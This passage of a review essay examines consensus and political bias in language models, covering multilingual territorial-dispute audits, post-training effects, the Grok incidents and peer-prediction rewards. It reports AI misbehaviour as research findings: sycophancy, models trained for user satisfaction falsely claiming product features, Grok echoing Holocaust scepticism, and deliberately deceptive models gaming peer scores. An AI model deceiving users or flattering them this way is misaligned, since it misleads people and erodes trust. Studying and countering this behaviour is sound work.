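Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, made the same kind of comparison for 251 disputed territories in the BorderLines dataset. They asked the models which claimant each territory belonged to, in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. For 161 of the territories, Wikipedia lists one controlling country. The table shows how often the models named that country, in per cent. The relative gap is the difference between the two rates divided by the second rate.

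| Model and instruction | Asked in the controlling country's language | Asked in other claimants' languages | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, base model | 71.6 | 36.9 | 94 |
| BLOOMZ, after instruction tuning | 67.1 | 48.9 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 63.2 | 22 |
| GPT-4, answering as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10 |
| GPT-4, answering as a citizen of a claimant country | 80.6 | 60.3 | 34 |

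A model that ignored the language of the question would have the same rate in both columns. Instruction tuning cut the relative gap in the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model by more than half. This tuning used example prompts and answers, so the model's answers became more uniform across languages without a reward. The tuned model also named the controlling country less often in English (50.3% of cases, down from 58.4%). A single instruction to answer as a peacekeeper or as a patriot had a sizeable effect on GPT-4's answers in either direction.

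This audit compares the model's answers with who controls a territory, which can differ from who has legal title to it. Russia controls Crimea, but most countries regard it as Ukrainian. GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, and only the first counts as a match. On the Golan Heights, it answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, though it noted that other countries recognise Syria's claim. The instructions always required it to pick one country, so the answers do not show how often it would otherwise have left the question open.

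*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. In English, all nine took Greece's side over the Aegean islands, and seven took Japan's side against Russia over the Kuril Islands. Eight took India's side on Kashmir, though most of these gave the opposite answer to at least one rewording. On the seven issues involving countries with different languages, a model's position reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

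The developer seems to matter as well. When Alali and colleagues asked five questions about China's policies and territorial claims, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five, while the other models mostly took the opposite side. But Chinese and American developers may differ in their training texts, rewards and instructions, and the models' positions alone are not enough to separate the effects of these.

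Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tried to separate the influence of a model's main training language from that of the question's language. They tested models built mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, along with GPT-4. On simple factual questions such as "What is your country's name?", the answers mostly followed the language of the question. On four East Asian disputes, including the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, the model's main training language had more influence, especially when its home country was a party. They used only 64 disputed questions. They also inferred each model's cultural orientation from its developers' nationality and intended users, so the measured influence of the model includes the effects of whatever those developers did after pretraining.

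The broadest recent audit, Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), covers only the war between Russia and Ukraine. Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. The difference between the two average ratings gives a score from −100 to 100. Averaged over the three models, the score favoured Ukraine in every language, by 70.5 points in Ukrainian, 53.9 in Swedish, 45.0 in Russian and 42.7 in Mandarin. The smallest lean was 27.3 points, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

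The lean towards Ukraine is not necessarily a bias, because the paired statements may not be equally well supported. The differences between languages are harder to justify, and they correspond to political divisions. In countries whose official languages produced relatively more Russia-leaning answers, people tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), and governments tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

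Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training texts in many languages, but does not trace it to them. A model's limited command of a language could produce a similar pattern. If a model gives middling ratings to statements it handles poorly, its lean towards Ukraine will shrink without any Russian influence. This might explain the result for Sango, but it is a weaker explanation for the difference between Swedish and Mandarin, which both have large written literatures.

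The result in Russian also counts against the simple account that models repeat the majority view in the training texts of each language. Unless most of the Russian-language training texts favour Ukraine, texts in other languages or later training must have influenced the answers. Earlier audits often found that a model sided with the speakers of the language in which it was questioned. In Chupilkin's audit, the language affected how strongly the models favoured one side, but not which side they favoured. Chupilkin tested newer models but also used different questions and scoring, so the contrast does not establish that language effects have weakened over time.

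An auditor can also build one side's position into the score. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in English and Chinese. An answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan). GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages, and Qwen3 Max passed none. An auditor who required the opposite position could get the reverse ranking from the same answers.

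Some of the conclusions also go beyond the results. Ko reports a language difference in 15 of the 17 models, but at least four had identical verdicts in both languages. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, which Ko interprets as a sign of propaganda aimed at English speakers. However, the Chinese questions used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan, so the answers may simply have drawn more on Taiwanese texts.

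### Opinions before and after post-training

A base model and its post-trained version share the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from what the developers did afterwards. This usually includes training the model to imitate example answers as well as training it with rewards.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compares base and post-trained models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On both, the base models' answers were closer to the distribution of human answers. The base models spread their probability over more options, while the post-trained models often put most of it on one or two.

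*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports the distance between Llama-2-7B's answers to survey questions and those of human respondents. On one set of questions, the distance was 0.173 for the base version and 0.308 for the chat version. On a second set, it was 0.206 and 0.383. After further training on survey data, the distances for the two versions fell to 0.106 and 0.109 on the first set, and to 0.121 and 0.148 on the second. Post-training had therefore moved the model away from the human distribution, but further training could largely reverse this.

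A narrower spread of answers does not show which answers remain. Suppose that respondents divide 45, 35 and 20 per cent among three answers. A model that always gives the first answer and a model that always gives the third have equally little variety, but only the first model amplifies the leading position. To test for consensus bias, researchers therefore have to compare the model's answer with those in a stated population or corpus, and the majority answer may differ between the population and the corpus.

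Alignment sometimes favors answers that take neither side. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used yes-or-no questions on which sources conflict. The base versions of Llama 2 mostly argued for one side, while the aligned versions more often presented both. Repeated answers to the same question also became more alike after alignment. The paper describes this as a gain in Overton pluralism, where one response contains several reasonable positions, and a loss of distributional pluralism, where separate answers divide as a population's views do. A researcher who sampled only one-word answers would detect only the loss of distributional pluralism.

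A model can also be one-sided before any post-training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), the base model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the held-out political questions. That figure does not show whether liberal answers were the majority in its training corpus. Rewards can also add a lean, as they may have in the truth-trained reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested.

The same study then trained models on one group's answers. Their default answers shifted heavily towards that group's position, and they became worse at answering from another perspective on request. Further training to recognise which answer a named group would give raised success on that task to 64% for politics and 78% for religion, but the share of default answers matching the original group's position stayed at 90% and 89%. A model can therefore get better at identifying a minority position and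 still rarely offer it unprompted.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) draws on a similar distinction by asking post-trained models to estimate the percentage of a group that would choose each option, rather than answer as a member of the group. A model might correctly estimate a 60–40 split and still take the majority side whenever asked for its own answer.

The choice of score also affects how large the amplification appears. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* selects questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers lie on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, but on many of them the parties' full distributions are similar. If one party divides 52–48 and the other 48–52, they count as complete opposites under a score based on majorities. A model that moves from one side to the other then appears to have switched parties, although both parties are almost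 evenly divided. Scoring against the full distributions changed the measured amplification by different amounts for different training sequences, because the resulting models also differed in confidence.

### Evasive wording

Surveys force a model to choose an option, but users usually get prose, in which it can avoid taking a position. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for truth. The researchers used a language model to look for four forms of it: empty rhetoric, true statements that mislead, unverified claims, and weasel words (vague phrases such as "many experts say"). Weasel words were the most common form in political contexts. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, so the result may not describe current systems.

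Such wording fits the prediction that rewarding models for avoiding refutation will favour claims that no document can contradict. But training to please users, or an instruction to stay neutral, could also produce it. Vague attribution is also sometimes accurate. An answer about 1914 may fairly begin with "Many historians argue" if it then names the historians and their evidence. The human raters who checked the labels agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, although the judge model matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time.

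Liang and colleagues have firmer evidence about the effects of training, from a simulated shopping task. Llama-3-8b acted as an assistant with information about a product, and a customer asked about a feature. The researchers compared its answers before and after reinforcement learning for immediate user satisfaction. When the information did not mention the feature, the share of answers claiming the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the information listed the feature as missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The increase was larger where the assistant had no evidence either way, the condition closer to a contested question. However, this training rewarded customer satisfaction, whereas a falsification-based reward would penalise at least the claims that the product information contradicted.

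They also measured whether the model's claims followed its own estimates:

$$\text{index}=1-|r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the probability that the model gives a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with those probabilities. After the training, the claims followed the model's estimates much less closely, even though the estimates themselves had not become much less accurate. A low index does not rule out consensus bias, though. If repeated texts have raised the probability of a mistaken account, a model that faithfully asserts what it considers probable will repeat the mistake.

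### Grok and the instruction to distrust the mainstream

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful case because its developer set out to avoid deference to the majority. Musk has said that he wants it to be maximally truth-seeking. In May 2025, xAI published the system prompt used when people question Grok on the social network X. A system prompt is text given to the model before it answers. In this one, xAI instructed Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A system prompt can change a model's answers without changing its parameters, so it is not a training reward.

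xAI published the prompts after Grok had repeatedly raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and said that the change had violated its policies. In the same week, Grok told a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jewish victims of the Holocaust without primary evidence. A later post from Grok attributed that answer to the unauthorised change too. Demanding primary evidence may sound like falsification, but Nazi records and population studies provide a great deal of it. A verifier that retrieved those documents would have penalised the answer.

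Also in May 2025, E&E News reported that Grok called climate change a serious threat but added that its urgency depended on perspective, and criticised extreme rhetoric on both sides. This resembles the false balance that Ortu and colleagues found in Grok-3-mini's failures, although the conditions were different.

In July 2025, Grok's published prompt included instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Days later, Grok posted praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and removed the instructions it held responsible. It said the cause was a change to code outside the language model, which had led Grok to echo extremist posts on X.

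The audits are compatible with xAI's distinction between the model and its instructions. On neutral requests, Grok-3-mini had the lowest failure rate of the five models that Ortu and colleagues tested. On the 24 issues, it changed its position less often than any other model in the audit by Alali and colleagues, and like most of the others, it criticised China's treatment of minorities. But when pushed to give the revisionist account of an event, it complied 83.9% of the time. A model can thus give mainstream answers by default and abandon them when prompted to. Neither audit tried to reproduce the conditions on X, so they do not prove that xAI's explanation is correct.

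In June 2025, Musk announced a plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correcting errors and adding missing information, and then to retrain it on the result. Rewriting a training corpus could change which position is the majority before any reward takes effect. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. The following month, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech found that much of its text closely followed Wikipedia, but that it cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

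Musk regards Wikipedia as politically biased and says that Grokipedia's goal is the whole truth, even if it will never be perfect. Ratings by Wikipedia's editors cannot settle that disagreement, because he disputes their judgement too. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore had good reason to also use quality ratings from outside researchers, which showed a difference too. A claim that cites a poor source may still be true, but the citation gives little reason to believe it, and distrust of mainstream sources does not by itself provide better evidence.

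Later versions of Grok need separate tests. Guey and colleagues included Grok 4.3 in June 2026, but they asked about inventions, not the Holocaust or the climate.

An auditor cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether a majority position came from the corpus, a reward or an instruction. An auditor who can run the model without its system prompt can test the effect of the instruction. To separate the effects of the corpus and the reward, the auditor needs copies of the model saved before and after reward training, and a count of how often each position appears in the corpus. Developers of commercial models rarely release either.

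## Rewards built on peer prediction and on modelling sources

A majority-vote reward needs no answer key, but it rewards agreement. Peer prediction also works without an answer key. It scores each report by its statistical relation to other reports, and researchers design the scoring so that simply repeating the expected answer gets a low score. Another approach, modelling sources, records who made each claim and treats the claim's truth as a separate unknown.

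### Answers that are more common than predicted

Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a well-known form of peer prediction, in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than predicted earn more. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the following score for a respondent who chooses answer $k$:

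$$u=\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the share of respondents who chose $k$, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this respondent's own prediction for answer $j$. The first term, the information score, is positive when the answer is more common than predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

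Suppose 65% of respondents to a survey say that the Bible identifies the forbidden fruit as an apple, and each respondent predicts that 80% will say so.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 80% | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.27 |
| No | 35% | 20% | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0.50 |

"No" wins, although almost two thirds of respondents said yes. The related "surprisingly popular" voting rule would choose "no" for the same reason. "No" is also correct, since the Bible doesn't name the fruit.

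A small model shows why this can work. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if the Bible named an apple, and 65% would say yes if it did not, because the apple is such a familiar image. Everyone starts with odds of two to one that the Bible names an apple, then treats their own impression as further evidence. By Bayes' rule, people who say yes predict that 83% will say yes, and people who say no predict 74%. If 65% say yes, the average prediction is 80%. Each prediction is a weighted average of 65% and 90%, so it lies between them. The actual share of "yes" is therefore lower than predicted when "yes" is wrong and higher when it is right.

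### Where the assumptions fail

The argument works only if people share a common prior, which means they agree on the starting odds and on how many people would say yes in each case. Their private signals must also be informative, meaning that each person's impression depends on the truth and changes what that person expects others to say.

Both assumptions are doubtful for a dispute about values. If 65% of a population considers euthanasia permissible, "impermissible" gets the higher score when news coverage leads people to predict 80%, and "permissible" does when large protests lead them to predict 55%, even though people's moral views and the arguments are the same in both cases. The score reflects how people misjudge one another's opinions, which has no clear bearing on whether euthanasia is permissible.

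The method can still be useful for opinion surveys, because Prelec designed it to reward honest reports even when nobody can verify them. An honest report that someone opposes euthanasia is worth having, but it isn't evidence that the opposition is justified.

A common prior is a strong assumption even for historical questions, which concern matters of fact. Historians from different national traditions may disagree about how many informed people would blame Germany if Germany really were responsible.

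A different problem arises when the respondents are all copies of one model. Mytsyk and colleagues treat 64 responses from the same model as 64 respondents. They argue that the model has no access to how often it gives each answer when it generates a single response, so the answer it reaches is informative about the others. But this is information about the model, not about the subject of the question. Five historians who have worked in different archives have different evidence about a battle, whereas 64 samples all come from the same training. If the model usually gives a false death toll because many reports in its training data copied it, drawing more samples will not reveal the copying.

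Whether the scores favour the majority position then depends on how the model mispredicts its own answers, even when the historical evidence is the same. In the invented 1914 example, the model's answers divide 60, 30 and 10 per cent among three positions. If it predicts exactly those shares, all three information scores are zero. If it predicts 80, 15 and 5, the scores are −0.29, 0.69 and 0.69, which favours the minority positions. If it predicts 40, 40 and 20, they are 0.41, −0.29 and −0.69, which favours the majority.

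### "Surprisingly likely" answers

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to apply the idea to language models. Goel did not ask a model to predict other answers. The score for response $r$ to question $q$ is instead

$$\tau(r,q)=\frac{P(r\mid q)}{P(r\mid \text{“?”})},$$

where the denominator is the probability that the model gives the response after seeing only a question mark. One example asks which Dutch city houses the government's headquarters. A model might give Amsterdam a probability of 50% and The Hague 40%. If the probabilities without the question are 10% and 1%, the ratios are 5 and 40, so The Hague wins. The division corrects for Amsterdam's general fame.

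Goel tested the score by using it to choose among the listed answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The models were versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, and none received further training. Accuracy rose by up to 24 percentage points overall and by up to 70 points in some categories, though not every category improved. Goel limited the study to questions with clearly correct or incorrect answers.

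The ratio would not correct for copying on a contested question. If thousands of pages repeat a false death toll whenever they mention a battle, that toll becomes more probable after a question about the battle. Its probability after a bare question mark barely changes, so the ratio rises with the number of copies.

### Truth-serum training against sycophancy

Mytsyk and colleagues used the full truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's stated opinion. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions on subjects such as science, health, capital cities and common myths, and paired each with a user's opinion. SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, produced 64 responses per question. Each response contained an answer and a predicted percentage of people who would say "true".

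On 100 test questions, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% of the time afterwards. Accuracy when the opinion was included rose from 80% to 93%. The table shows the change in both figures, in percentage points, for several rewards.

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
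| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |

Peer Truth Serum rewards a response for matching another response, and the reward is larger when that answer has been rare in the past. Its robust version has a stronger theoretical guarantee for small groups, but it made sycophancy worse. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the bonus for rarer answers produces the original version's improvement, but they note that the robust version's rewards are also noisier.

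The result for the prediction score is harder to explain. That score depends only on the predicted percentage and the group's answers, so a response gets the same score whether its own answer is honest or sycophantic. It still removed most of the sycophancy that the full reward removed. One possible reason is the prompt, where the model was told that answers more common than expected would be rewarded.

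Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a very large group and under their assumptions, an honest answer gets a higher reward on average than one that repeats the user's opinion, because only the honest answer reveals something about the model's distribution of beliefs. They do not prove that training will therefore reduce sycophancy. Under their mathematics, a group that always reports the opposite of its beliefs also gets the same information score as an honest group, so the method relies on starting with a model that is mostly honest.

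The improvement also did not carry over reliably to other models. On the same questions, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B showed no significant reduction in sycophancy. Phi-3-mini improved under the prompt used in training, but the researchers had to choose its saved version by hand, using the correct answers, because later versions gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. They ran each configuration once. After training on correct answers paired with invented user opinions, SmolLM3 changed 1% of its answers, and this training used about one eightieth of the compute.

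Resisting a user's pressure is useful on contested questions, but it does not remove a model's consensus bias. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve an error already present in the model.

The prediction prompt could cause another problem because it is about people's answers, while the score compares the prediction with the model's own responses. If a model blames Germany in 60% of its answers and predicts that 45% of people would, blaming Germany earns a positive information score. The reward would then push the model further from its estimate of public opinion, at least until its predictions adjusted.

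### Predicting another model's answer

The truth serum needs answers that a program can count, while essays on a disputed war rarely match word for word. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a written answer by how much it helps a separate model, called the expert, predict another participant's answer. The expert calculates the probability of a target answer $A_t$ twice, before and after reading a source answer $A_s$. The source earns

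$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

If the source raises the target's probability from 10% to 30%, it earns about 1.10. The participants take turns as source and target. The reasoning is that someone who can solve a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who can't solve it is less able to help predict the right solution.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on 37,079 questions from mathematics, science, law, the humanities and other subjects. They used the questions' known answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert that supplied the scores had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter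 judge rate the answers directly. The same training had little effect on models that had not first learned to deceive, so the experiment is mainly evidence that the method can repair deliberate deception.

A separate analysis compared average scores with average accuracy in different subjects. A correlation near 1 means that higher scores reliably accompany higher accuracy.

| Subject | Correlation |
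|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In the humanities, the score was almost useless as a guide to accuracy, even though the questions had accepted answers. In general knowledge, higher scores tended to accompany lower accuracy. These results are a serious obstacle to using the method on history. Qiu and colleagues also found that the method resisted deception less well outside science and mathematics, and suggest that participants' prior beliefs may differ more in those other fields.

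With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. A smaller expert resisted deception better, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Participants who share a false national history could cause the same failure without trying to deceive anyone.

In theory, a large and varied group can compensate for different priors. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then approximately the best strategy, provided that participants and experts come from the same population of beliefs and their disagreements are bounded. Larger disagreements require more participants and experts. With three possible answers, probabilities that differ by up to a factor of ten and moderate values for the other terms, their formula gives more than 400 of each. Fewer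 might be enough, but the training experiment had only four participants.

Even honest participants can produce scores that favour the majority. In the 1914 example, an expert might correctly expect the split of 60, 30 and 10. After reading one answer, the expert shrinks all its probabilities by a tenth and gives the freed tenth to that answer's position. Answers taking the three positions then score −0.003, −0.011 and −0.031 on average. The differences are small, but the training method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and ignores the size of the gap. In this example, it would usually teach the model to prefer the majority position. An expert that overestimated the majority's share could reverse the order of the scores.

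### Judges that assess one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to the models that judge answers. A generator answers a question, and three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each label the answer correct or incorrect. Each discriminator's reward depends on how its labels relate to those of the other two over a batch of answers.

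For each pair of discriminators, a two-by-two table counts how often they give each combination of the labels "correct" and "incorrect". If the table's entries are $a$ and $b$ in the first row and $c$ and $d$ in the second, its determinant is $ad-bc$. The reward is the product of the determinants from two separate batches.

Suppose each batch contains four answers. If two discriminators call every answer correct, the table contains one 4 and three zeros, so the determinant and the reward are both zero. If they agree that two answers are correct and two are incorrect, the determinant is 4 in each batch and the reward is 16. The discriminators are therefore rewarded for agreeing only when their verdicts vary from answer to answer.

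But the varying pattern need not be the truth. If both discriminators have learned the same patriotic history of a country, they might accept the two answers that favour that country and reject the two that criticise it, and so also earn 16. A third discriminator that followed archival evidence, and happened to accept one answer of each kind in each batch, would earn nothing when scored against either of them.

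The proof rules this out by assuming that discriminators' judgements are independent once the truth is known. Chen and colleagues justify the assumption by running the discriminators separately, but separate runs do not make errors independent when models have learned from similar texts. One discriminator was the same Qwen model as the generator, and another came from the same model family.

The method adjusts the discriminators' probabilities of outputting "correct" over repeated rounds, without retraining the underlying models. All the tests used factual questions with known answers. The table shows the accuracy of the discriminators' majority vote, in per cent.

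| Test | Best alternative | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU, many academic subjects | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The gains are substantial on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the improved result is still below the 25% expected from guessing. The discriminators also became more alike, with their separate accuracies on MMLU ranging from 42% to 63% before the rounds and from 68% to 69% afterwards. That is an improvement on an exam, but similar convergence on a contested question could remove a useful dissenting judgement.

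The generator earns a point when its answer fits the discriminators' majority verdict. The method therefore avoids rewarding mere agreement in the discriminators, but not in the generator, which writes the answers. Chen and colleagues say the method is limited to factual question answering.

### Recording who said what

Peer prediction uses the relationships among a set of reports. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose also recording, before training begins, where the reports came from. Their design, Scientist AI, is mainly meant to predict accurately without acquiring goals of its own. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true given all the data.

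The data would separate factual observations from claims. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as factual observations. Most other text is recorded as somebody's claim, with the source, place of publication and date. "Author A wrote X" is then an observation, while "X is true" is a separate unknown whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. During training, a second component called the Explainer must include the truth of X among the possible explanations of why A wrote it.

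This distinction gives the Predictor a way to discount repetition. Suppose the claim that more than 10,000 people died in a siege is 50% likely before any reports. An independent witness would report such a toll 60% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. Each independent report therefore doubles the odds, and $n$ of them multiply the odds by $2^n$. Once someone has published a report, copies of it may appear whether or not it is true, so they don't change the odds.

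| Where five matching reports came from | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Five independent witnesses | 97% |
| One witness and four copies | 67% |
| Unknown, with a 10% initial chance that four are copies | 80% |
| Unknown, with a 50% initial chance that four are copies | 69% |

Even a small suspicion of copying has a large effect. If the toll were true, five independent witnesses would all report it only 8% of the time, whereas one witness and four copiers would do so 60% of the time. Seeing five matching reports therefore raises a 10% suspicion of copying to about 55%. A verifier that only counted the reports would assign the claim a 97% probability in every row.

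The calculation depends on finding the connections between sources. Dates and publishers' names will often help, but they would help less with the scripted Chinese news that Waight and colleagues traced, most of which appeared outside known government and news sites. The Predictor would have to infer a common origin from similar wording and timing. It could miss a shared origin, or it could treat witnesses who independently used the same phrase as copyists.

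Labelling the data also involves judgement. Bengio and colleagues would treat text as a claim by default, but the designers could label some scientific statements as fact. If they labelled one side's account of a siege as fact, the Predictor would treat it as true. For questions of value, the records are neutral because everyone can agree that a particular person said "torture is wrong". Such a record does not show whether torture is wrong, and Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the Predictor would converge on moral truth.

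Bengio and colleagues prove that if training brings the Predictor close enough to the correct Bayesian probabilities on almost all the questions it receives, it will rarely be confident where those probabilities don't justify confidence. They assume that training brings it this close. Even the correct probabilities can be misleading if the data or the starting assumptions are poor. A separate theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, under stated conditions, but it does not address whether the Predictor would weigh historical sources well.

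Much of the system remains to be built. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for turning raw text into labelled records but do not provide a finished algorithm. They also assume that facts about the world will usually explain people's claims better than other claims do, and that the Predictor will interpret "X is true" as intended when almost all its evidence consists of people's assertions. A working system would have to test both assumptions, and contested history would be a demanding test.

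### Predictable changes of mind

Researchers can test one aspect of a model's reasoning on contested questions without knowing the right answers. A person who weighs evidence by Bayes' rule cannot expect in advance to become more confident. If $p_0$ is the probability before seeing the evidence and $p_1$ the probability afterwards, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_1\mid p_0]=p_0.$$

Under what statisticians call the martingale property, the probability someone assigns to a claim equals the average probability they expect to assign after seeing new evidence. For example, someone might think a claim is 60% likely before searching an archive for a supporting document. They would have an 80% chance of finding one if the claim were true and a 40% chance if it were false. There is therefore a 64% chance that they find one and raise their probability to 75%, and a 36% chance that they don't and lower it to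 33%. The average is still 60%.

*Martingale Score* (2025), by Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, turns this property into a test of confirmation bias. It compares a model's stated probability before and after reasoning across many questions and fits a line,

$$p_1-p_0=a+b\,p_0+\text{error}.$$

If $b$ is positive, the model tends to move further towards whatever it already believed. For example, if it goes from 60% to 70% on some questions and from 40% to 30% on others, $b$ is 1. The researchers applied the test to forecasting, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers, and found positive values of $b$ across many models and set-ups. Where correct answers were available, the score helped predict accuracy.

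A positive $b$ does not always indicate confirmation bias, because good evidence tends to push a model that starts out too cautious further in the direction it already leaned. Random variation in the first stated probability lowers $b$ and can hide real bias, because an unusually high first reading tends to be followed by a lower one.

The test also measures how beliefs change, not whether the initial beliefs were accurate. If copied texts have led a model to give a false account a probability of 85%, the model can pass by staying at 85%. A reward for low scores would therefore need to be combined with one for responding to new evidence, or a model could earn it by never changing its probabilities.

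## Pluralistic training objectives and their tests

Even when a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its developers still have to choose what it should tell users about an open question. They can train it to represent the disagreement instead of picking a side. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines three ways to do this: Overton, distributional and steerable pluralism. Researchers have since developed training objectives for all three.

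### Which form suits which question

Overton pluralism, in which one response gives all the reasonable answers, is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. The roadmap calls an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A popular belief can therefore count as reasonable without any evidence.

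A model with distributional pluralism, when sampled repeatedly, gives answers in the same proportions as the views held in a stated population. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from a perspective that the user or operator names, such as a school of moral philosophy.

Overton pluralism fits best where the evidence is incomplete, provided the response also includes how strong the evidence for each answer is. Distributional pluralism fits badly there because each user normally sees only one sampled answer. Suppose 60% of historians accept a death toll of 8,000 and 30% accept 12,000. A model that matched these proportions would give some users 8,000 and others 12,000, and neither group would learn that the figure is disputed.

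Steerable pluralism is most useful when people disagree about a definition. The question "Did this massacre meet the 1948 Convention's definition of genocide?" has fewer defensible answers than "Was it genocide?", and documents can settle more of it. If the user hasn't named a definition, the model can explain how the answer depends on the definition used.

When values differ, the right form of pluralism depends on what the user needs. Someone deciding how to vote on a euthanasia law may want the main positions side by side, a student preparing for a debate may want one of them argued well, and a pollster testing a questionnaire needs answers in realistic proportions. Only the pollster needs the model to reflect how common the majority view is. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with moral dilemmas cast doubt on whether such tasks need methods that preserve diversity, though its rubric may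 have caused the convergence it found.

### A reward for covering the positions

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover several perspectives without being asked to. Each response first lists its perspectives, one to a line, and then summarises them for the reader. The reward has the form

$$R=1.5\,c+0.3\,u+f,$$

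where $c$ is the share of a reference list of perspectives that the response covers, $u$ is the share of its own perspectives that are distinct from one another, and $f$ is worth up to 0.2 for correct formatting. In training, the first two terms rose in steps up to these limits.

To calculate $c$, a program measures how similar each listed perspective is to each reference perspective. A pair counts only if the two are each other's closest match and are similar enough. The program then removes both and repeats the search, so that five versions of one argument cannot count as five perspectives. Without this rule, the trained model's score on questions with five reference perspectives was 39.4 instead of 54.6.

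In the invented example about 1914, the starting model's answers split 60, 30 and 10 per cent among three positions. The table shows the rewards for different responses, assuming that the reward rises smoothly, every listed perspective is distinct and the format is perfect.

| Response | Coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 60% position | 1/3 | 1.0 |
| Only the 10% position | 1/3 | 1.0 |
| The 60% and 30% positions | 2/3 | 1.5 |
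| All three positions | 1 | 2.0 |
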